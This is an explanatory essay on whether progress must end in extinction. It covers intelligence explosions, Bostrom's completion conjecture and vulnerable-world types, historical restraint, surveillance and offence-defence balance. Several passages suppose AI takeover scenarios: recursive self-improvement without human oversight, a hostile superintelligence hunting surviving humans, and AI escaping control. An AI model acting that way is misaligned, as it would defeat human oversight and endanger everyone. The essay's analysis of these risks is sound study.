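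For now, the systems also lack the power to do anything on the scale of extinction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Kaplan writes that because people are so uncertain about AI's goals, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight."

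### A century of discoveries in ten years

An intelligence explosion might destroy humanity even if the AI did exactly as people asked. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, and they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI's labour overtakes human research effort, combined research effort should rise sharply.

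This research could produce some dangerous technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention biological weapons, drone swarms, nanotechnology and weapons nobody has thought of yet. People would be making discoveries, or drawing balls from Bostrom's urn, ten times as fast.

An intelligence explosion would bring some of the candidate processes closer than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect research to speed up most where reasoning and simulation are enough, and least where it needs slow or expensive experiments, as in high-energy physics. Triggering vacuum decay would still require impossibly large or precise machines, so faster reasoning would bring it little closer. A molecular assembler might come much closer, because designing one is largely a problem of calculation. Mirror bacteria fall somewhere in between. If laboratory work also sped up tenfold, the usual estimate of 10 to 30 years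 would shrink to between one and three, but faster reasoning would not make cells grow faster.

Human decisions wouldn't speed up to match. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century running at ten times its actual pace. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought the administration would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

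AI could also speed up vaccines, detectors and other defences, and advise decision-makers. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse on balance. But the order of discoveries would matter more. If a weapon would arrive two years before its remedy at today's pace, faster progress might shrink the gap to a couple of months. The gap could grow, however, if the remedy needs clinical trials and an act of parliament while the weapon needs only a clever design.

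### A process whose outcome people can change

An intelligence explosion could produce systems that kill everyone, ignore people or help them, depending on how their builders trained them and what checks the builders put in place. In the urn metaphor, the ball's colour would not be fixed when someone drew it. With the other candidates, the danger lies mostly in the process itself. A vacuum bubble, for example, would destroy its surroundings no matter who made it or why. A superintelligence that helped people might even protect them from the other candidates.

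The same flexibility would make a hostile superintelligence harder to survive. It could search for the last communities on islands and in bunkers, and try another method when one failed, so remoteness would protect people less than it does against a disease.

This candidate therefore comes closer than most to meeting the physical requirements for extinction, but it doesn't easily support a claim of inevitability. Even if progress must eventually lead to superintelligence, proving that extinction must follow would require showing that every way of building it leads to extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares make a narrower claim, about AI built with anything like present methods and understanding, and they wrote their book to persuade governments to stop in time.

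## Whether every possible invention gets made

Anyone who argues that progress must end in extinction has to show that research will eventually produce a self-propagating process that destroys humanity, even if it is difficult to develop and people would prefer not to. If someone was bound to build superintelligence, for example, persuading governments to stop building it would achieve little. The same applies to any other process that could destroy humanity in this way.

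### The technological completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which says that if scientific and technological research doesn't effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. In his view, funding decisions may speed up or delay a capability but not prevent it. People may reach a neglected capability by an indirect route, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. For example, reading the first human genome took an international project more than a decade and nearly three billion dollars. A laboratory can now read one in about a day for less than a thousand dollars.

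Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but so hard to develop that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Triggering vacuum decay may be an example. Alternatively, people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though research continues in other fields. Mirror bacteria would become an example if scientists agreed on a moratorium and kept to it permanently.

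Bostrom also gives a more modest version, in which people obtain most of the important capabilities rather than all of them. The difference matters here because the capability they missed might have been the one that would have killed everybody.

Bostrom adds that people may never use a capability even if they obtain it. Several countries have had hydrogen bombs since the 1950s, and none has used one in war. So the conjecture, if true, would show that people will discover how to make a self-propagating process, but not that they will release one. This is more reassuring for some processes than for others. A biologist could know how to make a mirror bacterium without making one, but a laboratory would almost have to let its AI try to improve itself without human help to find out whether it can.

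### Several inventors at once

The oldest evidence for inevitability comes from discoveries that several people made independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 of them and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had collected more than 260. He called them "multiples" and thought that all scientific discoveries were multiples in principle, so any discovery with only one discoverer needed explaining. His example of Henry Cavendish, recounted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, comes close to an experiment, because many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after his death and other scientists made them again.

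Lists like these are biased towards striking coincidences. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) instead checked each of about 190 historically important inventions from between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had at least described a workable version or seriously tried to build it. For 72, or 38 per cent, more than one had succeeded or come close. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel. The rate varied little between electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions.

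When several people independently invent the same thing, one of them can prevent little by holding back alone. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell beat Elisha Gray to the patent office with the telephone by only a few hours. If Bell had kept his design secret, Gray would still have had one. But inventors of the same period draw on the same pool of technologies and materials, so Bell and Gray were less independent of each other than two separate civilizations would be. Their arriving at the same invention is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a whole field stopped.

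### Discoveries that nobody made

No list of multiple discoveries can include an invention that was possible but that nobody made. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so nobody knows how many capable scientists it takes to make a solution likely. He warned that if funders supported only one or two teams, a discovery "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a while. Merton was arguing against cuts to research that looks redundant, but his reasoning applies equally well to cuts to research that looks dangerous.

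Multiples are much rarer when researchers count all the discoveries in a field rather than just the famous ones. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several such counts. Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, usually deposit their results in a shared database before they publish, so the database also records the teams that came second. About 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar figure, but the figure for American patents was only about 0.02 per cent.

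Clancy uses these rates to ask what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If someone else had a 2 to 3 per cent chance of publishing it each year, there would be a 54 to 67 per cent chance that it was still unpublished after 20 years. Important ideas attract more people, and if the yearly chance were 10 per cent, only 12 per cent of them would still be unpublished by then. This may explain why Potter, who looked only at major inventions, found so many multiples.

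Twenty years is a short time over which to judge a claim about what happens eventually, though. If an idea has a 2.5 per cent chance of being found each year, the chance that it is still missing after two centuries is less than 1 per cent, but if the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, that figure is 82 per cent. The yearly chance could also rise as tools improve, as Bostrom expects, or fall as scientists lose interest in the subject.

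An invention can take a long time to appear even after its ingredients exist. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas notes that people had been weaving for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. The ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them, according to an essay by Potter that (Roughly) Daily quotes. These delays don't contradict the completion conjecture, since both inventions did arrive.

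According to Clancy, ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the least likely to have a second discoverer, because few people are looking for them. A danger that nobody suspects would belong to this group. Humanity might overlook it for centuries, but someone might also come across it while looking for something else. Lemley, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, observes that when an invention really has only one inventor, the reason is often an accident or an error in an experiment.

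### A stream running downhill

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows a course that people can do little to change. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend an unusually confident version in *The future of AI is already written*. They are the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They expect humanity to develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

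Besides multiples, Barnett and his co-founders point to societies that developed separately. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, its people had been separated from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero and professional armies. The founders infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

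Their other main argument is that a country that refuses a powerful technology falls behind competitors that adopt it, and that people find ways around prohibitions. In the early nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet.

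Barnett and colleagues also discuss two apparent counterexamples. They think countries could easily restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and dams do the same job at a similar cost. Nuclear weapons are a fairer test, since nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them. They accept that human cloning looks like a genuine exception, but it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation.

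The nuclear weapons example is less one-sided than they suggest. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. Some of those states could rely on an ally's weapons, which supports the point about substitutes. But a country that abandons its programme doesn't refute the completion conjecture, which requires only that somebody obtain the bomb.

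In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago replies at length to Mechanize. Drago co-founded a company that builds AI to assist individual people, so both sides have a commercial interest in this argument. Barnett and his co-founders list the wheel among the inventions shared by separate civilizations. Drago points out that the peoples of Mexico and Central America put wheels on toys but never on carts, although the Maya built long, straight, paved roads. A lack of suitable draught animals doesn't fully explain this, because people could have pushed handcarts.

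Drago also objects that no evidence could count against the determinists. If a technology arrives, they say it was inevitable, and if people reject it, they say it wasn't useful enough. This is a fair criticism of the broad claim about all technologies. Mechanize's founders also make a narrower claim, that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages. People can test that claim if they estimate the advantages before they know the outcome.

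The convergence of ancient societies is good evidence about useful things that people could make with simple materials, but much weaker evidence about advanced science. No two isolated societies separately developed modern chemistry or particle physics, so we have only one example. Kelly (2010) suggests in *Convergence* that if we could replay history, very similar inventions would appear in a very similar order. Nobody can run this experiment, but wars have temporarily split the scientific world in two.

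Clancy reports that during the First World War, the share of citations that scientists gave to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent, and the two sides' research topics moved further apart each year. Clancy also describes how Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, before he learned that Soviet scientists had done extensive work on such problems. These cases count against the idea that science proceeds in a fixed order, although the separations were short and incomplete, so the two sides might have converged later.

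### Who would want it?

Multiple discovery, convergence and competition all depend on people wanting the result. Nobody profits from a process that kills its maker, so ordinary competition doesn't push anyone towards one for its own sake. A company couldn't sell vacuum decay, and a country that released a world-killing organism would kill its own people along with its enemies.

Work on a useful technology could lead to a closely related dangerous one, as von Neumann feared. For example, research on synthetic cells will bring mirror bacteria closer even though hardly anyone wants them.

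People could also pursue a useful invention without recognizing its danger. On Nielsen's magnesium planet, a chemist experimenting with oxygen and sparks could accidentally burn the world. Yudkowsky and Soares fear something similar about superintelligence, since they think companies are competing to build something that would kill everyone.

A government might even want the power to destroy everyone as a threat it hoped never to carry out. Edward Teller, who had once worried about igniting the atmosphere, later planned 10,000-megaton bombs, which Maas describes as capable of destroying a continent. The bombs never got past the design stage.

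The pressure to discover therefore varies greatly between the candidates. It is strongest for AI, because the product people want could also be the thing that might kill them. It is weaker for mirror bacteria, because biologists can build synthetic cells and mirror drugs without taking the last steps to a mirror organism. Grey goo is no longer as closely tied to useful nanotechnology, because a nanofactory doesn't have to survive in the wild. Vacuum decay has no obvious use, although physicists might one day want enormous accelerators for other reasons.

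### Technologies that people have held back

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases where someone seemed to have a large incentive to pursue a technology but did not. AI Impacts has investigated three of them closely. Its estimates of what people gave up are accurate only to within about a factor of ten.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
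| Geoengineering (deliberately cooling the Earth) | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine challenge trials (deliberately infecting volunteers) | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Ethics boards slowed research, since they risk blame for harm but get little credit for benefits |

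Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, gives social norms much of the credit in these cases, especially where regulators enforce them. A drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have risked a fine and, far worse, the complete loss of its standing in medicine.

Norms can also change quickly. For decades climate scientists treated geoengineering as nearly taboo. In 2006 the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on cooling the Earth with particles in the upper atmosphere, and within two years the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold. Even so, campaigners stopped small outdoor experiments.

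Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted. Replacing coal with nuclear power would save lives through cleaner air, but no company could collect most of that benefit. Pfizer might have gained little by finishing its vaccine a month earlier. The sums in the table are what society lost, but the decision-makers may have given up far less.

The cases have another weakness as tests of the completion conjecture, because governments and ethics boards mostly restricted the use of capabilities that already existed. People already knew how to build reactors, and researchers had run at least 60 challenge trials between 1970 and 2018. Geoengineering is the only case in which people held back much of the research itself.

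Biologists held back research in 1974, when Paul Berg and other prominent scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that a modified bacterium might spread drug resistance, a toxin or cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists everywhere complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. By 1982 a company was selling human insulin made by modified bacteria. The pause worked well, but its organisers wanted to make the research safe enough to continue.

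Human cloning is a better example of lasting refusal. Scottish scientists announced the first clone of an adult mammal, Dolly the sheep, in 1997, and a Chinese team cloned monkeys two decades later. Nobody has credibly reported cloning a baby. The ban on editing the genes of future children has been less successful. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, although most scientists in the field thought nobody should do this yet. A Chinese court later sent him to prison. One person broke the norm, and the damage was limited because edited genes don't spread from person to person.

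The ban on biological weapons shows how badly an agreement can fail. Joy cited the United States' decision to give up these weapons as a model for giving up dangerous research. An international convention banned them in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The convention had no inspection system, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992. Korzekwa cites the programme as the best example of a government doing in secret what almost everyone considers unethical.

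Maas thinks that lists of restraint are probably too short, because a technology abandoned before it was built leaves little trace. His own catalogue includes radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. He accepts that governments dropped some of these because they looked unworkable or too expensive, which isn't really restraint. Secrecy can also hide failures of restraint. For years, outsiders who didn't know about the Soviet biological weapons programme would have counted the Soviet Union as a success for the Biological Weapons Convention.

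### Is restraint only a delay?

Determinists can reply that all these pauses are short. Most have lasted about fifty years or less, and the conjecture sets no deadline. No historical record could refute this objection, because a technology that people have refused for a thousand years might still be developed the next year. But no record could show that every possible invention eventually gets made either, so the objection is weaker than it seems.

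Delaying a dangerous invention can be enough if a defence comes first. People would not have to refuse to make mirror bacteria forever, only until they had ways to detect and destroy them. The capability would still arrive, as the conjecture predicts, but it would be much less dangerous by then. This doesn't work for vacuum decay, for which nobody can suggest a realistic defence.

A delay can also last longer than its organisers intend. Korzekwa describes how opposition to nuclear power from about 1970 reduced the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply. High costs then discouraged construction even where the law allowed it. A technology held back early may remain too expensive or unreliable to attract much interest.

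A technology is also easier to give up when it has a good substitute. Drago's favourite example is renewable energy, which couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors paid to develop it. It now competes on cost, so countries can give up coal and still have cheap electricity. Barnett and his co-founders accept the principle, since they use substitutes to explain why countries could do without nuclear power, but they doubt that anything could substitute for AI that replaces human workers. Drago thinks AI that assists people might, but admits that this is very speculative.

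Restraint has to be more complete to prevent a self-propagating process than it was in most of these cases. Korzekwa points out that the risks of earlier technologies mostly grew with how much people built, so two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one. If a single AI system could threaten the whole world, restrictions as successful as those on nuclear power would still not be enough.

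### When people believe that something is inevitable

According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), writers who make claims of technological inevitability usually start with one technology that has grown exponentially, extend the trend to technology as a whole, and assume that it will continue. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal production and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil later extrapolated similarly from computer chips. He accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but argues that the next one takes over and grows faster.

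Critics have not always done better. The forecaster Theodore Modis thinks that what looks like exponential growth is often the middle of an S-shaped curve, which flattens as it approaches a limit. In 2005 Modis fitted such a curve to internet use and predicted that it would level off at around 72 per cent of people. Use in the United States has since passed 90 per cent. Fisher and Severini conclude that both sides choose a curve based on beliefs about history that the data can't confirm or refute.

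They argue that anyone who calls transformative AI inevitable has a heavy burden of proof, and must be certain that machines can be intelligent, that the past is a reliable guide, and that progress will stay exponential. They don't claim that transformative AI is impossible. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, which makes it much easier to believe that machines can be intelligent. But rapid progress isn't evidence that nobody could have stopped it, especially when companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars to achieve it.

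Believing that a technology is inevitable can also help make it so. If every laboratory expects its rivals to build a dangerous system, each has a reason to build it first. Fisher and Severini suggest that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, the main reason will be that enough powerful competitors believed it was. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and Drago asks why a company would need to recruit people for something that would happen anyway. Mechanize's founders can answer that they are only making it happen sooner, but the timing matters a great deal if safety measures need time.

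### A proposal to slow AI down

Even some of the competitors want a way to slow down. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reports on a post by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They call for an international body that could slow the most advanced AI development if necessary, and they reject full automation, which Mechanize's founders call inevitable. They also soften OpenAI's goal of an automated researcher by March 2028, and now think that AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by then, alongside people.

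A body that could ask AI companies to slow down would test the determinists' narrower claim, because AI offers large and fairly quick advantages and has no substitute. If companies slowed down at the body's request while a rival was close behind, this would be better evidence for restraint than geoengineering or cloning, where it isn't clear that anyone was giving up much.

The body would also have to find out what each company was doing. Korzekwa points out that people would soon notice a nuclear power plant under construction, but might struggle to tell a data centre training a new AI from one updating a search engine.

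Maas describes a common worry that if only some developers hold back, less scrupulous ones will take their place. He also observes that governments and companies have found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to develop and offered no profit along the way. AI companies already earn money from each new model, so they have less reason to stop.

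## Who would start the process, and whether it could be stopped

Even if people know how to start a deadly process, it will destroy humanity only if someone sets it off, by mistake or on purpose, and every attempt to stop it fails. How likely this is depends partly on the technology and partly on how people govern one another.

Bostrom calls the present arrangement the semi-anarchic default condition and defines it by three features. States can't watch people closely enough to prevent every serious crime, even crimes that more than 99 per cent of the population condemns. No authority can reliably make countries cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely. Many mostly want money, status or comfort, while a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they had to sacrifice a great deal to do it. Even well-run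 countries fail to prevent some murders, and this failure would matter far more if one murderer could kill a billion people.

### Four routes to disaster

Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, according to why people would cause the disaster.

In a type-0 vulnerability, a technology has a hidden danger, and people who intend no harm use it after an ordinary amount of checking. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly turns the Earth into strange matter. Accidental vacuum decay, black holes from colliders, and grey goo that escapes from a laboratory also belong here. Mirror bacteria might have belonged here if someone had made them before 2024, when few of the scientists interested in them had seen the danger.

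The burning atmosphere is a less clear example. If the physicists of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the air, and had needed ten more years to settle the question, they would have wanted to wait. But they might have tested the bomb anyway for fear that Hitler would get one first. If the air had then ignited, rivalry would have been as much to blame as bad luck.

Type 1 covers technologies so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would probably devastate civilization. Bostrom illustrates it with "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes that it had needed only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Szilard could have kept quiet, but others would have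 had the same idea, and he couldn't have persuaded them to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason, and some would have succeeded. After explosions had destroyed a few cities, the police might have confiscated all the glass and batteries they found, but people would have hidden some.

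The cost of energy doesn't rule out such a bomb. Nielsen calculates that electricity equal to the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale prices. We are protected because the material is hard to make, which nobody knew in advance. A deadly pathogen that a small team could engineer would also be a type-1 vulnerability, as would mirror bacteria or grey goo if they became easy enough to make.

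In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with fairly ordinary motives have an incentive to do something catastrophic. During the later Cold War, neither superpower could expect to survive a nuclear war it started, largely because neither could sink all of the other's missile submarines at once. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track. The side that struck first might then escape retaliation, so each would have a reason to attack before the other did. A race to build superintelligence could create similar pressure, since a cautious developer might have to choose between releasing an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

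Type 2b covers harms that are small individually but ruinous in total. In Bostrom's example, the climate is several times as sensitive to carbon dioxide as it really is, so that ordinary driving and heating warm the world by 15 or 20°C. Most self-propagating processes don't fit this type, because one release is enough to start them. The exception is a social process that Bostrom mentions briefly, a mob that grows because it kills anyone who refuses to join, though it would be unlikely to reach every island.

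A technology can also change type. Superintelligence would be type 0 if all its developers wrongly believed it safe, and type 1 if anyone with a few good chips could build a dangerous version.

### One person in a million

Suppose that one person in a million would start a process that killed everyone, and that N people are able to. Each of them refrains with probability 1 − 1/1,000,000. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody tries is

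(1 − 1/1,000,000)^N ≈ exp(−N/1,000,000).

| People able to start it | Expected number who try | Chance that nobody tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 10 million | 10 | 0.005% |

Widening access from 1,000 people to 100,000 still leaves a good chance that nothing happens. Another hundredfold increase leaves about one chance in 22,000.

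AI could quickly increase the number of people able to start such a process. Nielsen (2025) argues in a talk that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power and makes dangerous technologies easier to build, rather than that a system escapes control. An obedient AI that taught advanced biology to everyone would increase the number of people able to start the process unless it also refused dangerous requests.

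One in a million is a guess. Bostrom finds it plausible that the true share is higher, which would mean more than 8,000 people worldwide. The figure also needs a time period. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models E capable people, each with a chance P of acting in any one year. Civilization survives y years with probability (1 − P)^(Ey), and has an even chance of lasting about 0.7/(EP) years. If there are a million capable people and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of acting per year, that is about 700 years.

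Many who try will fail. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and a belief in a coming apocalypse. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo and killed nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeds, then even with ten million people able to try, the chance that nobody succeeds is back to 90 per cent. This estimate depends heavily on who counts as "able", because far more people can follow a paper about a pathogen than can make, test and release one.

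The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose the true share of capable people who would try is equally likely to be two in a million or zero. The average is still one in a million, but with ten million capable people the chance that nobody tries is about 50 per cent instead of 0.005 per cent. Real motives may be linked in this way. Years of laboratory training may filter out nearly everyone who would want to destroy the world, or one ideology could win over many biologists at once. The first attack could also inspire others.

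Reducing the number of people who want to do this would help surprisingly little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know how many attackers a future technology would need, even to within several orders of magnitude, and halving the residual reduces it by only about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If the number needed could lie anywhere in a range spanning three to six orders of magnitude, halving the residual prevents disaster in 5 to 10 per cent of cases. If one attacker is enough, preventing disaster requires reducing the residual to zero.

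### Getting the defence first

Even if people are bound to invent everything eventually, they may be able to change the order. Bostrom recommends slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, a policy he calls differential technological development. For example, he would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, which could make bomb material cheaper, and encourage better ways to spot disease outbreaks. The world is vulnerable from the time someone makes a dangerous invention until protection becomes affordable, so developing the defence earlier shortens or eliminates that period.

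The market is unlikely to provide enough safety by itself. Nielsen points out that companies supply too little of it because it is roughly a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who pays. He suggests taxing technologies for the harm they do to others. This would be difficult for human extinction, because the tax would have to be set and collected before the harm occurred.

Bostrom thinks developing protection before the weapon can provide more time but can't solve every case. In some cases, protection may be much harder to invent than the weapon, or the attacker may keep the advantage however far technology advances.

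Restricting materials has worked fairly well for nuclear weapons. Nine states have them, and as far as anyone knows no terrorist group ever has. For biology, Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. For advanced AI, *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) identifies the chokepoint as a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. But restrictions fail when the ingredients are as common as glass, or when people learn to do without a scarce ingredient. Secrecy lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die.

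Bostrom concludes that the only general remedies are policing good enough to stop almost anybody in time and global governance strong enough to make countries cooperate. Stopping a pathogen that one person could release would require both, because the release could happen in a single country that refused to watch its citizens.

Even a perfect police force and a wise world government together could not prevent every disaster, because they could approve the fatal experiment. Bostrom defines a type-0 accident as one that well-coordinated people would still have caused, since they would have judged the benefits to outweigh the risks.

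### The surveillance this would take

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very strong policing might look like. Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom estimates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

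Suppose again that ten million people could start the process, so that about ten try. The police would need a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping each attempt to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all.

False alarms would be a problem too. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it flags about a thousand innocent people for every plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public might well support locking up a hundred innocent people to catch each plotter. Even that ratio would require an error rate of one in 10,000.

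Bostrom also worries that someone might use a dangerous discovery only days or hours after someone else published it. Governments can't build a surveillance system that quickly. They could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he accepts that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a ready-made system that someone could switch on and use for oppression. Requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone could use it might reduce the risk.

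Nielsen would look for a gentler design, "provably beneficial surveillance", that detects catastrophic plans while giving very strong guarantees of privacy and freedom. He is encouraged by how little harm Apple has done with what it knows about him, which is far more than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. But Apple, unlike the Stasi, can't imprison anyone. Nielsen doesn't offer a worked-out design.

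### The danger from the protector

A government strong enough to prevent every attack could itself be a catastrophe. States have carried out most of the largest massacres in history, often against their own people. A world state would have no rivals, and its victims would have nowhere to flee. Its rulers might suppress inventions that threatened their position, including protective ones. They would also want powerful AI to watch everyone and weapons that nobody else had, so they might build some of the things they were supposed to prevent. And a government that has the power to solve a problem may not use it.

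In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable to things like easily made nuclear weapons, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

Surveillance might create attackers. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, the people who would destroy civilization if they could. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If harsh policing stopped 90 per cent of attempts but made ten times as many people want to try, it would achieve nothing. The novel illustrates how repression might radicalize someone, but it isn't evidence of how often that happens, and Ćirković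 doesn't estimate how large the effect is.

Bostrom can reply that he has already conceded much of this. He warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, and he offers the vulnerable world hypothesis as one reason for stronger policing and governance, without claiming that it outweighs the reasons against. He adds that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a brutal one built in a panic. This is a fair defence of his paper, but nobody knows how to build institutions that powerful and keep them decent for centuries.

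Even a bad world government might be enough to prevent extinction, though. A tyranny that kept people alive would be dreadful, but it would still disprove the claim that progress must kill everyone.

### Looking into the urn

Ćirković's other objection is that Bostrom mostly treats invention as a matter of luck, like drawing balls from an urn, and asks how to control the results. Ćirković would rather map how technologies depend on one another, including those nobody has built yet. Finding a fault among a car's thousands of parts might seem hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but a mechanic knows roughly what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. With a good enough map, people could identify black-ball technologies and avoid developing them.

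Mirror life is the best evidence that people can foresee such a process early enough to prevent it, since scientists recognised the danger before anyone could make mirror life. This is also compatible with Bostrom's view, because differential technological development already requires some foresight.

A complete map looks much less likely. The inhabitants of Nielsen's magnesium planet couldn't have marked fire on their map before they understood the chemistry. Ćirković answers such doubts with a list of experts who wrongly declared things impossible, among them Orville Wright, who said no aircraft would ever fly from New York to Paris. These mistakes are a reason not to call the map impossible, but they also show how badly even inventors can misjudge where their own field is going. Like any early warning, the map could also guide an attacker.

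### Whether defence can keep up

Much of the case for universal surveillance assumes that attackers gain new powers while their targets stay as weak as before. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to this assumption in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He points out that in the scenario he is answering, the leading AI rapidly acquires overwhelming destructive power while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a discussion of the post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as preferring to "armor the sheep" rather than hunt down all the wolves.

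Armour has a particular advantage against something that spreads by itself, because nobody has to prevent every release as long as each outbreak dies out. If an infected person would normally infect three others, then cleaner air, masks and vaccines that together block more than two-thirds of infections bring the reproduction number below 1. Ten attackers would then cause ten small outbreaks instead of a pandemic. This would be far harder against mirror bacteria, because crops and wild plants would need protection too.

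Better technology can favour either attack or defence. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2019 study by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe of what happens in computer security when both sides invest more. They found that extra investment can help attackers at first and defenders later.

A simple model shows why. Suppose that each side finds any given flaw in a program with probability p, which rises with effort, and that defenders repair the flaws they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defender doesn't, which has probability p(1 − p). This rises from 9 per cent at p = 0.1 to 25 per cent at p = 0.5, then falls to 1 per cent at p = 0.99. Even then, a program with a thousand flaws would have about ten that the attacker could use, and for some purposes one is enough. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out, the result also assumes that defenders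 make the investment.

AI could favor either attackers or defenders. *Sovereign by necessity* argues that the outcome depends on whose costs fall faster. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) adds that once both sides use AI, an attacker gains from weakening the defender's AI as well as from better attacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology, and that AI may increase it.

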